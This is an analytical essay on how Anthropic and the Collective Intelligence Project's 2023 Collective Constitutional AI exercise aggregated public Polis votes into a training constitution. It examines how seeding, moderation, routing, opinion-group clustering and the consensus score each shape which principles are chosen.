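# How the aggregation procedure shapes AI constitutions drawn from public input

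## What a publicly sourced AI constitution is and how one is made

An AI constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train or steer an AI model. To make a publicly sourced constitution, an organisation asks members of the public how an AI system should behave, collects their suggestions and votes, and turns them into a text for training. The main example is Collective Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in decisions about technology. About 1,000 American adults took part, and Anthropic trained a language model on the resulting list of 75 principles.

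Participants wrote short statements and voted on one another's. A small team then produced those 75 principles by choosing which statements to keep, which to merge and how to phrase the result. Another team could have made different choices for equally good reasons. How much these choices matter depends first on what a constitution does in training.

### How written principles train a model

Developers commonly teach a language model to behave well through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's responses, and their judgements, usually tens of thousands of them, provide the training signal. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human judgements about harm with judgements a model makes using written principles.

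Their method has two stages. In the first, the researchers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it a prompt that is likely to draw out a harmful answer. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify whatever is harmful, unethical or illegal in its response, and it writes a critique saying that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be against the law. Next they ask for a rewrite, and the model advises against the idea. The cycle can run several times, and the researchers draw a principle at random from the constitution at each step. They then fine-tune a language model (train it further) on the final revisions.

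In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt in a set, and a model chooses, in a multiple-choice format, which is better according to a given principle. These choices, together with human judgements about helpfulness, train a preference model that scores responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the fine-tuned model to produce responses that score highly.

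The principles therefore act one at a time. The model has no rule for weighing one against another, and an idea that appears in five principles comes up more often than an idea that appears in one. Both the length of the list and the repetition in it affect what the model learns.

### Why developers turned to the public

Bai and colleagues used only about ten principles, which they said they had picked in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and they thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work. By 2023 Anthropic was using the method on Claude, its commercial model, with a constitution that its employees had compiled from outside sources, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and from their own experience with models. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the blog post that reported the public exercise, Anthropic acknowledged the "outsized role" that developers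 play when they select a model's values themselves. It also expected questions about the democratic legitimacy of AI to become more prominent. The method appealed to the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) because it steers a model through written principles, which made it possible to train on a text that the public had helped to write.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) take a further reason from the philosopher Iason Gabriel in *Collective Constitutional AI*, the research paper on the exercise. On Gabriel's view, the task is to find principles that people widely consider fair, without first having to settle on the true moral theory. People who disagree about the principles may still accept the outcome of a fair process. Huang and colleagues offer their method as one approach to such a process, since every participant has an equal ability to express views and vote. But if the fairness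 of the process justifies the text, equal votes are only part of that fairness, because participants had no say in how the team grouped, scored, merged or reworded their submissions.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023), a call for proposals, offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and publish its code. OpenAI wanted a broadly representative group to exchange opinions, deliberate and decide by a transparent method. It let each team choose the method, mentioning majority voting, elected representatives and randomly selected juries as options. It did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now". Nearly 1,000 applications arrived from 113 countries, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), and the ten winning teams tried methods ranging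 from video deliberation to mathematical guarantees of representation.

### The 2023 exercise

Anthropic and CIP collected the public's views with Polis, open-source software for gathering opinions from large groups. Participants see short statements one at a time, in semi-random order, and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass" for each. They can also add their own statements, which must be under 140 characters, according to *Participants*, a help page from The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis. Participants can't reply directly to each other, a restriction the nonprofit defends as a way to keep out trolls, and they don't have to vote on every statement. As the votes accumulate, an algorithm sorts participants who voted alike into opinion groups.

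The team recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, in a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography. It admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without that filter had brought in a lot of spam. On the opening screen, the team invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and told them that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. The team also supplied 21 seed statements, which are statements that the convener (the organisation in charge of such an exercise) writes before voting opens. They served as examples of suitable statements, because participants in pilot runs without them had often been confused and had proposed out-of-scope statements.

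Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people would average 38. The figures may come from different stages of data cleaning. CIP's moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they judged irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275 statements. From these, the team took the statements with the strongest support across both opinion groups that Polis had found, merged those that overlapped, and rewrote them as instructions for comparing two responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The team left out one statement that put the common good above individual preferences and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had consensus across the groups.

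*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (Anthropic, 2023) lists 75 principles. Most concern honesty, fairness and the avoidance of harm, but a few are more unusual, such as one favouring the response with "the least jealousy towards humans". Anthropic's own constitution had 58 principles, and the two shared roughly half of their concepts. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

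Anthropic then trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a small version of Claude. The "Public" model was trained on the 75 principles and the "Standard" model on Anthropic's 58. Everything else was the same, including the random seeds, so only the constitutions could account for a difference between the models. The two scored almost identically on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and human raters judged them similarly helpful and harmless. But the Public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a benchmark that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out the information needed to answer it.

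Both companies have since moved to other formats. For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its Model Spec (its document on how its models should behave) and changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long explanatory document, on which it had sought feedback from outside experts. The 2023 exercise is still the easiest for an outsider to trace from individual votes to a finished list.

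### The choices along the way

In order, the choices that Anthropic and CIP faced were these:

1. Whom to ask. They took a sample of US adults with some knowledge of generative AI, after considering social media advertisements, their own networks and AI affinity groups.
2. How to ask. They used a modified Polis, and abandoned a prototype on a different platform, All Our Ideas, at the last minute.
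3. Which seed statements to supply. Seven of the 21 drew directly on Anthropic's existing constitution.
4. Which submitted statements to admit. Moderation cut 1,127 to 275.
5. Who sees which statement. They left this to Polis's routing algorithm.
6. Which participants and comments to discard as invalid.
7. How to group the participants. Polis's standard method gave two opinion groups.
8. How to score agreement. They used group-aware consensus, which multiplies together a statement's approval rates (the share of its voters who chose "agree") in all the groups.
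9. Where to put the cutoff, the point at which statements stop getting in. They stopped at 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95.
10. Which statements to merge, and into what.
11. How to reword them as instructions to a model.
12. How to use the principles in training. They gave no principle extra weight, and they trained both models on the same set of prompts, which Anthropic later called a likely mistake.

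Choices 1 to 5 shape the votes, so rerunning them requires new participants. Anyone can change one of choices 6 to 11 and rebuild the constitution from the same votes, because the team published its anonymised data and the notebook it used. Changing choice 12 requires a new training run.

Huang and colleagues write that selecting statements by score, merging them and rewording them all introduce "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning that an analyst can choose among several reasonable ways of handling the same data. They add that each of these later steps may weaken the case that the principles represent the public's preferences. They tried to limit the problem by using a numerical score, rewording as little as possible, and having two or three people work independently and then settle their differences by consensus. These precautions guard against one person's arbitrary choices, but not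 against an influential choice of score or cutoff, because everyone worked with the same one. Huang and colleagues leave sensitivity analyses of the method to future work.

### What could be sensitive

Sensitivity here means how much the constitution changes when one defensible procedural choice replaces another and the votes stay the same. A choice is defensible if the convener could give participants a good reason for it. Several alternatives to the 2023 procedure easily meet this standard, since the people who ran the exercise raised them. They could have kept duplicate statements, which Anthropic concedes would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better. They could also have kept every statement and weighted each by its score, or set the cutoff by the number of principles instead of the number of ideas.

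The same votes can produce different constitutions depending on how they are aggregated, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 700 participants fall into one opinion group and 300 into another, that everyone votes on every statement, and that there is room for one more principle. Statement X has 95% approval in the large group and 60% in the small one. Statement Y has 78% in both. If the convener ranks statements by approval across all 1,000 participants, X wins by 84.5% to 78%. If the convener ranks them by approval in the group that likes each one least, Y wins by 78% to 60%. Both rules seem reasonable, since the first counts every voter equally and the second protects the smaller group.

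Replacing one principle with another changes the constitution but may have very little effect on the model's behaviour. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) compared preference models trained on two constitutions, one written against specific bad traits and another that focused only on what is "best for humanity". The general version was only slightly weaker at discouraging the traits. If one broad aim can work nearly as well as a targeted list, replacing a single principle out of 75 might not noticeably change how the model behaves.

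A single line can still matter. The Public constitution favours the "least scary" response, while the Standard one has no such preference. When Huang and colleagues requested a very scary story about death, the Public model declined and the Standard model told one. They had written their prompts to bring out such differences, so the exchange doesn't show how often they arise in ordinary use. They also have no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution, so the evidence on behaviour is much weaker than the evidence on the list of principles.

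The convener's claim about the public can also depend on the aggregation procedure, even where the model's behaviour does not. If swapping X for Y changes nothing the model does, it may well still be true that participants broadly wanted an honest assistant. It is harder to defend the claim that these are the principles the public chose, because the same votes would have supported a different list under an equally reasonable rule. The political scientist William Riker raised the same objection to elections. Anthropic's blog post describes the exercise as perhaps one of the first in which members of the public "collectively directed the behavior" of a language model. Huang and colleagues say that they want to avoid overly strong claims about the will of the US public as a whole. Collective direction is a strong claim, and it is justified only if other defensible procedures would have produced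 much the same list.

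## Which statements are put to the vote, and who sees them

A statement can become a principle only if somebody writes it, the moderators admit it and participants get to vote on it. Anthropic and CIP influenced each of these steps before they calculated any scores. Since nobody can rerun these steps without new participants, the best evidence about their effect comes from the appendices to Huang and colleagues' paper and from the records of other Polis conversations.

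### Who could take part

Anthropic and CIP screened people with two multiple-choice questions, which asked what topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month and what news articles they had read in the last four months. Both questions listed generative AI alongside options such as the economy, TikTok and food, and Anthropic and CIP invited only people who chose it both times. Pilot runs without this screen drew spam, including a rambling message about somebody's vacation.

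Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screen required much more than that, since people had to have recently both read about generative AI and talked about it at home. The sample may not have matched US adults on race, which the survey company's tools did not cover, and it did not match them on interest in AI. It's hard to say how this affected the constitution, because the people who failed the screen never voted. People who discuss ChatGPT with their families could be more enthusiastic about it than average, or more worried.

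The team filtered participants again after the vote, removing those it considered invalid. The two opinion groups in Huang and colleagues' chart add up to 1,094 people, 92 more than the final sample, so the chart probably shows the data before this step. Neither the paper nor the blog post explains what made a participant invalid.

### What became of the seed statements

The team chose its 21 seed statements from a longer list of candidates. It tagged each candidate by type, for example as promoting a behaviour, avoiding one or concerning rights, and aimed for a roughly even spread. It tagged eight of the 21 as "potentially controversial", including one on prioritising the needs of marginalised communities and another on protecting free speech even when the content might be offensive.

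Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference to the final output. Moderation left 275 statements, they argue, and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. Their appendices contain both the seeds and the 75 principles, which makes a partial check possible. The wording of nine seeds reappears among the principles with little change:

| Seed (abridged) | Principle | Drawn from Anthropic's constitution? |
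| --- | --- | --- |
| Be as helpful to the user as possible | 31 | No |
| Don't say racist or sexist things | 60 | No |
| Don't be threatening or aggressive | 20 | Yes |
| Don't cause harm to the user or anyone else | 57 | No |
| Act in accordance with universal human equality | 65 | Yes |
| Respect the human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment | 40 | Yes |
| Don't endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | 25 | Yes |
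| Don't act in a way that might threaten humanity | 24 | Yes |
| Don't provide information without being very confident of it | 68 | No |

None of the eight controversial seeds reappears in this way. The closest is a seed against endorsing conspiracy theories, which resembles principle 43, but the wording differs enough that a participant may have written the statement behind that principle independently. The team reported leaving out two statements for lack of consensus, one on the common good and one on individual liberty, and both were seeds. The other four missing seeds concerned balance on political issues, professional advice, human-like identity and obedience to the user. The idea of balance still entered the constitution through statements that participants wrote themselves.

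Nine of the 21 seeds passed, about the same rate as for all statements. A little under half of those passed, because the team's cutoff lay just above the median score. Whether a seed got in seems to have depended on whether people agreed with it. For six of the nine, participants had also submitted something similar. One participant wrote, for instance, that AI should help humans as much as it possibly can. Without those six seeds, the constitution would probably have contained much the same ideas in other words.

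The remaining three concern threats, human rights, and torture and slavery. Participants may never have raised torture or slavery in a discussion about chatbots, or they may have raised them and had their statements removed as duplicates of the seed. The appendices don't show which happened.

Tracing the wording also misses any influence the seeds had on what participants wrote. Participants who arrived when fewer than 30 statements were available had to vote on all of them before adding their own. The first people to write statements may therefore have had to read all 21 seeds, and later participants read what those people had written. Even if few voters had extra exposure to the seeds, as Huang and colleagues argue, those few were well placed to influence everyone after them.

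The seeds also complicate the comparison between the public's constitution and Anthropic's. Five of the nine surviving seeds came from Anthropic's constitution. In the blog post, Huang and colleagues give two examples of public principles that resemble Anthropic's. The first, on human rights, is one of those five seeds. The second, principle 43 on conspiracy theories, nearly matches a seed that also came from Anthropic's constitution. Participants approved of these principles, but the resemblance is poor evidence that the public arrived at them independently.

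### Seeds in other Polis conversations

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) offers a way to compare the 2023 exercise with ordinary uses of Polis. Gelauff searched online for public mentions of Polis conversations and obtained usable data for 271. The main analysis covers the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear voting period, with about 6.5 million votes in total. Gelauff also read the Polis source code to work out how the software selects statements. The sample isn't random, because no public index of Polis conversations exists. A single Slovak organisation ran 22 of the 119. The study is observational, so it can rarely establish what caused a pattern.

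The conveners of these conversations wrote a median of 23 seeds, so Anthropic and CIP's 21 was typical. But the public submitted many more statements than usual in 2023, so seeds were only about 2% of the statements submitted and about 8% of those left after moderation, compared with 17.6% of all statements in the median conversation. This supports Huang and colleagues' view that the seeds had limited weight.

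Participants also tend to like seeds less than they like one another's statements. Among seeds with at least seven votes from people other than the author, 70.1% won majority agreement, compared with 84.2% for participants' approved statements. People disagreed in 29.4% of votes on seeds and 17.0% of votes on participants' statements.

Gelauff leaves the reason open. Participants may see many agreeable statements and then write more like them. Conveners may also include contentious seeds on purpose, as Anthropic and CIP did. The comparison also favours participants, because moderators have already removed some of their statements, while conveners don't normally reject their own seeds. Even so, people often vote seeds down, so seeding a view evidently isn't enough to get it into a constitution.

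### What the moderators removed

CIP alone moderated the 2023 exercise, using criteria that the team had set in advance. It removed 852 of the 1,127 statements, leaving 24%. In Gelauff's open-ended conversations, where people typically vote on a small share of the available statements, moderators approved 39% of participants' statements.

Many of the removed statements were duplicates or nonsense, and few people would object to removing those. Deciding which statements are irrelevant or infeasible takes more judgement. CIP removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. It removed a statement about keeping up with current events because that would take more than a change to the constitution. It also rejected a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI.

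Training on a constitution can't connect a chatbot to the police, so these decisions make sense if the only question is what this training method can do. But a person who wants AI to report crimes is also taking a position on whether an assistant should put the law above its user. CIP's decision meant that support for this position, however broad, could not affect the result. CIP could have reworded the statement, for example to favour responses that encourage users to report crimes. It did rewrite some others, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users", and the idea remained as principle 10.

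CIP didn't apply the feasibility test consistently either. A statement about learning from mistakes passed moderation and became principle 63, although the model could not learn from its conversations. When Huang and colleagues asked the two models whether they could learn new things, the Public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to be continuously improving. The Standard model correctly answered that it couldn't. The Public model's false answer is what one would expect from training on principle 63, though a single exchange doesn't prove that the principle caused it.

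A more general worry is that moderators remove opinions they dislike. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements with others in the same conversations that had the same number of votes. The rejected ones drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, but most of the difference came from people passing, and the increase in disagreement was not statistically significant. This suggests that moderators mostly removed statements that people found confusing or irrelevant. The finding covers only statements that collected at least ten votes before their removal, and nobody can tell how people would have voted on those that moderators blocked from the start.

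### How Polis chooses the next statement

Polis draws each statement at random, but some statements are more likely to come up than others. Gelauff gives the formula. Suppose that S people have responded to a statement, of whom A agreed and P passed. Let E be its extremity, which is its distance from the centre of the map of opinions that Polis calculates from the votes. Statements that divide the opinion groups lie further out. Polis first estimates the rates of agreement (a) and passing (p), and then combines them:

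- a = (A + 1) / (S + 2)
- p = (P + 1) / (S + 2)
- importance = (1 − p) × (E + 1) × a
- priority = [importance × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Statements with higher priority are more likely to appear. If two statements have the same extremity and ten votes each, and everyone agreed with the first but disagreed with the second, then a is 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second. Nobody passed on either, so everything else is equal, and the first has 11 times the importance. Squaring this gives it 121 times the priority. After thirty unanimous votes on each, it has 961 times the priority.

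Few statements get unanimous votes, and the effect is much milder for ordinary ones. If 70% of people agree with one statement and 30% agree with another, and the rest disagree, the first has only four times the priority of the second.

A pass lowers a statement's priority more than a disagreement does, because it both lowers a and raises p. By the same formula, a statement with ten passes has 1/121 of the priority of one with ten disagreements. If the first few readers pass on a clumsily worded statement, it may rarely appear again.

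The last part of the formula is a bonus for new statements. It multiplies the importance by 9 when nobody has voted, by 3 after ten votes and by 2 after fifteen. After squaring, a new statement has roughly ten times the priority of an evenly divided one with twenty votes.

Weighted routing changes how many people vote on a statement, but doesn't directly change what proportion of them agree with it. The approval rates of unpopular statements are therefore based on fewer votes, and a statement with an unlucky start has little chance to recover. Weighted routing also weakens the argument that only the first voters were more likely to see the seeds. After the bonus has faded, a statement that nearly everyone supports still has about four times the priority of one that splits its voters evenly, if the two have the same extremity and few people pass, so the popular seeds could have continued to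 appear often throughout the exercise.

The 2023 exercise probably used this formula. Polis gave all statements the same priority until January 2018, and a bug had the same effect between March 2025 and July 2026, but the standard software used the weighted version in between. However, Anthropic and CIP used a modified Polis. The only change to its voting rules that Huang and colleagues describe is the 30-vote minimum, and they mention Polis's routing algorithm in the blog post without specifying the version, so these accounts don't confirm that the exercise used the weighting. Gelauff suggests measuring the effect of the weighting by comparing conversations from the period of the bug with others, which would be a useful test.

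Polis also records an automatic "agree" from whoever submits a statement. To check whether authors do agree, Gelauff predicted their views from their earlier votes, based on how other people's votes on those earlier statements correlated with votes on the new one. This was possible for 6,980 statements, and the author was predicted to disagree with 18.5% of them. Some people may submit a view they oppose to see how others respond. The predictions could also be wrong, since authors never had the chance to vote on their own statements. One extra vote makes little difference to a statement with a hundred others, though it could matter for one with ten. In 2023, the 275 surviving statements averaged about 139 votes each, assuming that the published total excludes votes on removed statements.

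### How little each person saw

Participants voted on an average of 38 of the 275 statements, or about one in seven. The reported average of 34 would make it one in eight. Dividing the 38,252 votes by the 1,127 submitted statements gives 33.9, so the reported figure may come from dividing by statements instead of participants. That would be a simpler explanation than data cleaning. The published data should settle the matter, since a standard Polis export includes the number of votes each participant cast, according to The Computational Democracy Project's help page *Export*.

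Participants were told they could finish after 40 votes, which probably explains why the average is close to that number. Low coverage is also normal for this kind of exercise. In Gelauff's open-ended conversations, the median participant voted on 15% of the available statements in the first session. In conversations with a small set of statements, the median was 93%. The median time spent voting was 226 seconds in both kinds of conversation, and people cast similar numbers of votes (27 in the open-ended conversations and 33 in the others).

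A convener who admits more statements therefore can't expect people to cast many more votes. Gelauff estimates that when a list has 10% more statements, each person casts only about 2% more votes. If CIP had admitted all 1,127 statements and people had cast the same number of votes, each person would have seen about 3% of the list. Strict moderation gave every remaining statement more votes, but it also gave CIP more influence over what the public could choose. A convener could avoid part of this trade-off by asking people to vote on a short fixed list, but then people couldn't add their own ideas.

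Any two participants also voted on few of the same statements. If each person had voted on 38 statements drawn evenly from the full 275, two people would have shared only about five. The real overlap was probably somewhat higher, because early participants had fewer statements to choose from and weighted routing would have shown popular ones more often. Even so, about 86% of the possible votes were missing when Polis sorted participants into opinion groups.

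## Opinion groups and the consensus score

Anthropic and CIP used group-aware consensus (GAC) to rank the 275 statements that passed moderation. A statement's GAC score is the product of its approval rates in the opinion groups. Each vote raises or lowers one statement's approval rate. A participant's votes together also determine their opinion group, and moving the participant to another group can change the score of every statement they voted on.

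### How Polis sorts people into groups

Polis begins with a table that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, who developed the software, explain in *Polis* (2021) how it turns this table into groups. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If a participant didn't vote on a statement, the software fills the gap with the average of the votes cast on it. For instance, if two people agreed and one disagreed, everybody else gets +0.33. The software leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes, a minimum its developers call "somewhat arbitrary".

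With 275 statements, each participant's votes define a point in 275 dimensions. Polis reduces these to two with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method. PCA finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. These two directions become the axes of a flat map, where people who voted alike tend to land close together. Statements that almost everyone agrees with barely affect the map, because they do little to separate participants.

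Before this step, the software subtracts each statement's average from every entry in its column. A filled gap then becomes zero and doesn't move the participant, so people who cast few votes end up near the centre whatever they think. To compensate, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 38 of 275 statements, the factor is about 2.7.

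In 2021 Small and colleagues reported a bug in this correction and planned to fix it in a later release. The software counted statements that moderators had removed as if everyone had voted on them, which brings the factor close to 1 for everybody in a heavily moderated conversation. If the bug still existed in 2023, when CIP removed 852 statements, the same person's factor would have been about 1.1. The bug probably made little difference to the groups, because participants could finish after 40 votes and many of them therefore needed a similar correction anyway.

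Polis then groups the participants on the map by k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres, K, on the map and assigns each participant to the nearest one. Each centre then moves to the average position of its members, and the two steps repeat until nobody changes group. To save computation, Polis first makes 100 small clusters this way and then combines them into two to five opinion groups.

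The software chooses among these four options using the silhouette coefficient, which measures how well separated the groups are. For one participant, let a be the average distance to the other members of the same group, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The coefficient is (b − a) / max(a, b). It is close to 1 for someone deep inside a well-separated group and close to 0 for someone on a border. Polis picks the K with the best result. While voting continues, a new K must come out best four times in a row before the software adopts it, so that the number of groups on the screen doesn't keep changing.

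The coefficient compares one group with another, so it is undefined when there is only one group. The procedure therefore always divides the participants into at least two groups, even if their opinions don't form separate clusters.

Small and colleagues illustrate the method with a Taiwanese conversation about regulating Uber. After moderation and the seven-vote minimum, the conversation had 98 statements and 1,238 participants, who fell into one group that favoured Uber and another that opposed it. The first direction on the map captured 22% of the variation in the votes and the second 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%, even though the groups matched a dispute that everyone involved would have recognised.

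### Objections to the method

In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) criticises all three steps. Filling the gaps with averages attributes to participants attitudes they never expressed, which Grossi considers a problem for a democratic process. The objection is serious where most of the table is empty, as it was in 2023. However, Polis calculates approval rates only from votes that people cast, so the filled-in votes can affect a constitution only by putting people in the wrong group.

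Grossi also notes that PCA is not designed for yes-or-no data like the votes on Polis. PCA minimises the total squared distance between the participants' original positions and their positions on the map. Grossi asks whether anyone could justify this goal on democratic grounds. A map can score well on this measure while badly misplacing a few people whose opinions don't follow the main division.

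K-means raises a similar problem. It keeps the total squared distance between participants and their group's centre small, but can still leave some people far from that centre. Grossi points to "fair clustering" algorithms, which are designed for other goals, such as giving every sizeable set of similar people a centre near them. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm would have produced different groups in 2023, though someone could use the published votes to find out.

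The developers, Small and colleagues, had already conceded part of this criticism. They describe their handling of missing votes as "somewhat ad hoc", acknowledge that it relies on assumptions that weighted routing violates, and hoped to adopt one of the more principled methods that statisticians have developed. The Computational Democracy Project says on its help page *Opinion Group* that there is no single right way to detect opinion groups. A convener could even define the groups by people's answers to a few hand-picked statements.

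The Computational Democracy Project's best defence is the purpose of the groups, which its help page *Opinion Groups* describes as helping participants see where they stand in relation to others and find common ground. Rough groups may be good enough for that, and a participant who finds them misleading can ignore them. But Anthropic and CIP used the groups to decide which statements would train a model. Participants could not ignore a mistake there, so the groups need a stronger justification for this use than for their original purpose.

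### How stable the number of groups is

Polis recalculates the groups as votes come in. Each calculation starts from the previous map, centres and number of groups, so the final result depends on the order in which the votes arrived as well as on the votes themselves. To see how much this matters, Gelauff took the final votes from 112 of the conversations in the study of Polis exports, kept the software's other settings and calculated the groups from scratch. The number of groups stayed the same in 70 conversations, rose in 33 and fell in 9.

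The recalculation found four or five groups much more often, in 27 of 112 conversations, compared with 9 of the 114 for which Polis had recorded a number. Gelauff claims only that the same votes and settings can support either result, not that the new numbers are more correct. Randomness in the software explains little of the difference, since six different random starting points gave identical groups in 97.8% of cases across 180 conversations.

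Gelauff was also unable to reconstruct the reported groups from the exported data, because an export preserves only the final state. The export does list each participant's group, so an outsider can recalculate GAC from those groups but can't confirm that the groups follow from the votes. The 2023 exercise may be easier to check than most, because Huang and colleagues published their own group calculations along with the votes.

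The method sorted participants into two groups, with 708 and 386 members in the raw data. Two is the lowest number of groups it can return and also the most common, occurring in 85 of the 114 conversations, so the result is weak evidence that Americans divide into two camps over how chatbots should behave.

Participants may not have formed distinct opinion groups, judging by Huang and colleagues' own polarisation index. The index is 1 minus the absolute difference between the share of voters who agree and the share who disagree, so it is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when the two sides are equal. The median across all statements was 0.25, which corresponds to a split of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passes. People this close in their views could plausibly count as one group. With only one group, GAC would have been the same as overall approval, and grouping would not have affected the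 ranking.

### How GAC works

Small and colleagues estimate the probability that a member of group g agrees with statement s as follows:

P(agree | g, s) = (1 + agree votes in g) / (2 + all votes in g)

The score is the product of these estimates over all the groups. With two groups, A and B, it is:

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

The result lies between 0 and 1. The Computational Democracy Project, which calls the score group-informed consensus, explains that the pseudocounts (the extra 1 and 2) smooth the estimates for statements with few votes and prevent division by zero. A statement with no votes gets an estimate of one half. If 9 out of 10 people agree, the estimate is 0.83, and if 90 out of 100 agree, it is 0.89. Huang and colleagues cite the Project's definition of the score and refer to an "estimated probability", so they presumably smoothed their figures too.

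With about 139 votes per statement and only two groups, smoothing could not have changed much in 2023. It would matter more if there were many small groups. In a group of 50 people who each voted on one statement in seven, a typical statement would get about seven votes. Even if all seven agreed, the smoothed estimate of agreement would be only 0.89. A statement could fall in the ranking just because too few people in a small group had seen it.

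Passes count as votes, so they lower the score as much as disagreements do. If 70% of each group agrees and the other 30% passes, GAC is 0.49, the same as if the 30% had disagreed. The pass button on participants' screens read "Pass / Unsure". A statement that confuses people can therefore score as low as one they oppose.

The scores in 2023 ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. Each score is the product of the two groups' approval rates, so it is lower than the rates themselves. If both groups approve equally, a GAC of 0.70 means about 84% approval in each.

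### Whom the score protects

Small and colleagues write that GAC helps to "protect from tyranny of the majority and respect minority dissent". The Computational Democracy Project explains that one small group united against a statement can keep its score low even when every other group supports it unanimously. The score is meant to favour a statement with 70–80% support in all groups over one that only a few large groups support. With three groups, a statement with 75% approval in each scores 0.42, while one with 100% in two groups and 10% in the third scores 0.10.

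Every group has the same weight in the product, whatever its size. In 2023 the 386 members of the smaller group together had as much influence as the 708 members of the larger one. If the two groups' approval rates were similar, each member of the smaller group therefore had roughly 1.8 times as much influence as a member of the larger group.

This protection extends only to minorities that the clustering detects. Suppose that 100 of those 386 people all reject a statement that the rest of their group approves at 95%. The whole group still approves at 70%, and if the larger group approves at 95%, GAC is 0.67. If Polis had put the 100 dissenters in their own group, the same votes would have given the statement a score below 0.06, assuming that about one in seven of the dissenters had voted on it.

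An opinion group also differs from a demographic minority. GAC protects people who share a religion or a disability only if they vote alike and differently from others. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the results by demographic characteristics, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that their participants spoke for any particular population. Their results therefore don't show whether the smaller group contained more people from any minority.

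A small group can block a principle but can't add one by itself. If 98% of the smaller group and 40% of the larger group want a principle, its GAC is 0.39, far too low for inclusion. The Public constitution contains a principle on accessibility for people with disabilities, but that principle needed wide support from people without disabilities. Minorities that want principles that lack wide support need a different kind of rule, such as one that gives each group a share of the places in the constitution.

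### The same votes under different groupings

The ranking depends on the groups. Suppose two statements compete for one place and the groups have the sizes found in 2023. Statement X has 95% approval in the larger group and 75% in the smaller one, while statement Y has 86% in both. X leads by about 88% to 86% across all participants, but Y leads on GAC by 0.740 to 0.713.

Y scores higher than X mainly because both groups have equal weight. The plain average of X's two approval rates is 85%, already below Y's 86%. Disagreement between the groups lowers X's score by only 0.01. When two groups' approval rates each differ from their average m by d, the product of the rates is m² − d², and for X, d is 0.10.

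If Polis had split the larger group in two, and both halves still approved of X at 95% and of Y at 86%, X would now lead by 0.677 to 0.636, although nobody had changed a vote. Such a split could happen if the halves disagreed about something unrelated to either statement. X takes the lead because the people who like it most now supply two of the three numbers in the product, rather than one of two. If Polis had split the smaller group instead, Y would have led by 0.636 to 0.534.

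The table compares GAC with other ways to score the same two statements:

| Rule | X, two groups | Y, two groups | X, larger group split | Y, larger group split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall approval | 0.879 | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.860 |
| GAC | 0.713 | 0.740 | 0.677 | 0.636 |
| Geometric mean of the groups | 0.844 | 0.860 | 0.878 | 0.860 |
| Lowest group | 0.750 | 0.860 | 0.750 | 0.860 |
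| Geometric mean weighted by group size | 0.874 | 0.860 | 0.874 | 0.860 |

The geometric mean is the square root of GAC for two groups, the cube root for three, and so on. For any set of groups, it ranks statements in the same order as GAC, so it has the same weakness when a group splits. Its advantage is that scores stay comparable when the number of groups changes. A statement with 86% approval in every group scores 0.86 with any number of groups, while its GAC falls from 0.740 with two groups to 0.470 with five. With GAC, a convener who set a fixed minimum score would therefore admit far fewer statements if Polis found more groups. Anthropic and CIP filled a fixed number of places, so only the order of the statements mattered for their selection.

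Scoring each statement by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least avoids the reversal in the table, because splitting a group into halves that vote alike doesn't change the minimum. But this rule is very sensitive to splits that reveal disagreement within a group. If the smaller group splits into equal halves that both approve of X at 75% but approve of Y at 98% and 74%, X wins under this rule by 0.75 to 0.74. Y still leads clearly on GAC, by 0.624 to 0.534.

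Weighting the groups by size also removes the reversal, but X then wins under both groupings, so the smaller group loses most of the protection that GAC was supposed to provide. A convener who wants small groups to count for more than their numbers has to decide what qualifies as a group, and the ranking depends on that decision.

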